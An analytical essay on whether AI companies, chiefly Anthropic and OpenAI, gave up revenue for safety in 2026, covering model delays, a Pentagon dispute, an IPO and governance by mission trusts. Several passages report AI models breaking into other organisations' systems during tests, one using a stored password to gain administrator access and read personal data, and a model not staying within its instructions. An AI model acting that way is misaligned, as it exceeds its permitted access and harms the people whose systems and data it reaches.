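| September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay within its instructions | Sales from a planned October release | Not disclosed |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Dario Amodei announced it |

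Anthropic began supplying American defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir in November 2024 and won its own contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It then refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February 2026, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk to national security", NPR reports.

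The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, little more than a day's revenue at the rate it was earning by the third quarter. The label was a bigger threat because it could frighten off other companies that work for the military. An analysis from Fudan University argues that Anthropic uses its limits on military work to build a reputation for responsibility, which strengthens its market position. The refusal may well have pleased some customers and staff, but Anthropic is unlikely to have expected to profit from a fight with its own government.

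This decision, too, was only partly about safety. Amodei argued that current AI is too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision, which is a safety argument, but his objection to mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said its contract contained similar limits.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and gave access only to selected partners. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later said the delay had begun in February and that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

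Holding Mythos back may have cost Anthropic less than four months of sales from the model. Anthropic told investors that a shortage of computing power, more than a lack of customers, was likely to limit the industry's sales. The chips that would have run Mythos for the public could instead run other models that customers were already paying for.

The trust's part in the Mythos decision is unclear. Stavros Gadinis said the trust's agreement with the founders had helped, but the trustees have not described what they did. According to Amodei's timeline, Anthropic began holding the model back about two months before the trust's appointees gained a board majority, though they could have resisted an early release later.

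OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked another company. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, describes a two-week halt to some training, along with tighter security controls. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A company that did not know why its agents had escaped would have had good commercial reasons to stop and find out, so a more ordinary company might also have paused.

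OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as a reaction to an emergency, because the model had not been released. But how much OpenAI gave up depends on how soon a replacement arrives, and weeks later thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2.

Meta also delayed a model over safety concerns, although Mark Zuckerberg controls the company and it has no independent body to protect a mission. He mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta has not said how long the delay lasted or what it cost.

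### How much Anthropic's own pauses cost

Anthropic stopped some work in August after four of its models entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. A testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, contrary to instructions. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours, and in one, a model used a stored password to gain administrator access and read someone's personal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

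Anthropic suspended some of its security tests and some riskier training. Stopping a badly isolated test protects outsiders, but the company learns less about its models until testing resumes. Suspending a test is therefore an unusual safety investment, and the suspension would count against Anthropic if it sold its next model without running the test.

Anthropic first disclosed the delay to its next model in its October prospectus. The company said it had put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for more than a month to guard against theft of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property. On 30 November, Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks and that Anthropic also wanted to improve the model's alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

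Preventing theft of the weights is partly a commercial aim, because a thief could use them to do harm but would also be taking Anthropic's most valuable property. Mathur reports that Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which serves both purposes. The alignment work is better evidence of a sacrifice for other people's safety.

Outsiders cannot easily estimate what a six-week delay in launching a model would cost Anthropic. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth above its third-quarter level of about $1.3 billion a week, launching it six weeks late would cost around $1.6 billion in sales, or a little over 1% of what the company raised from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. The cost would be far higher if customers left for a rival during those weeks and stayed there.

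Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training begins, so they must take Anthropic's word for the delay. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The METR researchers working inside Anthropic could verify the delay by confirming both dates, and could also check whether the company used the time for safety work.

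Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, closing at $106.45, according to Ortutay. Investors plainly did not panic, but the rise is poor evidence that they welcomed the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

Six weeks is also short compared with what some critics think is necessary. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. By that standard, none of the choices in 2026 came close to what safety required, regardless of what companies spent or gave up.

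### Releases and accidents that suggest haste

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for its mission. thezvi replied that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. Critics of Anthropic and its rivals cite several cases in which they say the companies did not make such sacrifices.

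Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. In its draft prospectus, the company said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Amodei's essays concern the most advanced research, so a company could keep selling new versions of existing models without contradicting them. But most of what Anthropic postponed was future work, and it still released the products that brought in money that autumn.

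An earlier dispute concerned Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define its next level of safeguards before reaching the level that Opus 4 required. The first version of its policy had called for detailed warning signs, which were missing. Anthropic answered that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version set thresholds for the next level.

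Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 than to any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Jared Kaplan said the company wanted to lean towards caution when it was unsure, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. The release also included a weaker version of an old promise. TIME noted that Anthropic alone judged whether it had followed its policy.

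Anthropic could still give up revenue for safety by enforcing its usage rules better, and the amount at stake is unusually easy to estimate. The company estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, The Indian Express reports. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, and it told investors that better enforcement could reduce its revenue. Some of the violations were probably harmless to the public, since the figure includes breaches of commercial terms. Even so, if the percentage fell while Anthropic's detection methods improved, that would be some of the clearest evidence that the company had given up money for safety.

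Anthropic's rivals have also drawn criticism. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August.

Companies with every kind of structure had accidents in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates when four of them reported that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems.

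| Company | Date it disclosed the break-in | Victims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations |
| Meta | 5 August | One company |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies |

The companies differed more in how they disclosed these events. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its May break-ins after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. OpenAI took responsibility for the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems after Hugging Face had already detected it. Anthropic's review looks like the best of these responses, but it began only after every developer had learned from OpenAI's accident what to look for.

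### Companies with and without mission guardians

OpenAI and Anthropic, where guardians of the company's mission can choose most of the board, have announced costly pauses more often than Google, Meta or xAI. They also received the two highest safety grades from the Future of Life Institute in 2025. This is what one would expect if their structures worked, but the sample is so small that, even if structure had no effect, these two would take the top two of five places one time in ten.

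Announcements are also a biased measure. Anthropic markets itself as a careful company, so it gains more than Google does from announcing a delay. Google may have held back models without saying so. A company that trains its models more carefully from the start might also need fewer pauses, so a long list of them could be a bad sign.

Even a much larger difference between the companies would be hard to attribute to corporate structure, because several other things changed during 2026. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed people throughout the industry. Sam Altman called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. In the same month, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement warning that AI could advance faster than anyone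 can control it.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, added to the pressure in October by demanding information from Anthropic about the safety of its products. Even a chief executive who answers to no trust or foundation would have had reasons to be more careful that autumn, and Meta's delay suggests that its chief executive was.

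Founders' beliefs make it even harder to tell whether a company's structure causes its caution. Founders who fear AI are more likely both to give a trust power over their company and to delay a dangerous model. Anthropic's founders might have held Mythos back even if they had set up an ordinary company and kept all the votes. The structure would then reflect their caution rather than cause it, at least while they run the company.

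A company also gives up less by being cautious when it leads its rivals, which is why Gadinis added that Anthropic had delayed Mythos when it thought it was ahead. By the third quarter, OpenAI's Astra had impressed customers more than several of Anthropic's models, yet Anthropic still delayed its next training run. That weakens the view that Anthropic is careful only when it is ahead. But in September it launched Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available, so it may have felt safely ahead again by the time it announced the delay.

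Comparing Anthropic's own decisions with each other avoids some of these problems, because its founders and legal form stayed the same. In February 2026, it refused the Pentagon's terms, began holding back Mythos (by Amodei's account), and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Only the first two decisions put safety or principle ahead of keeping up with rivals.
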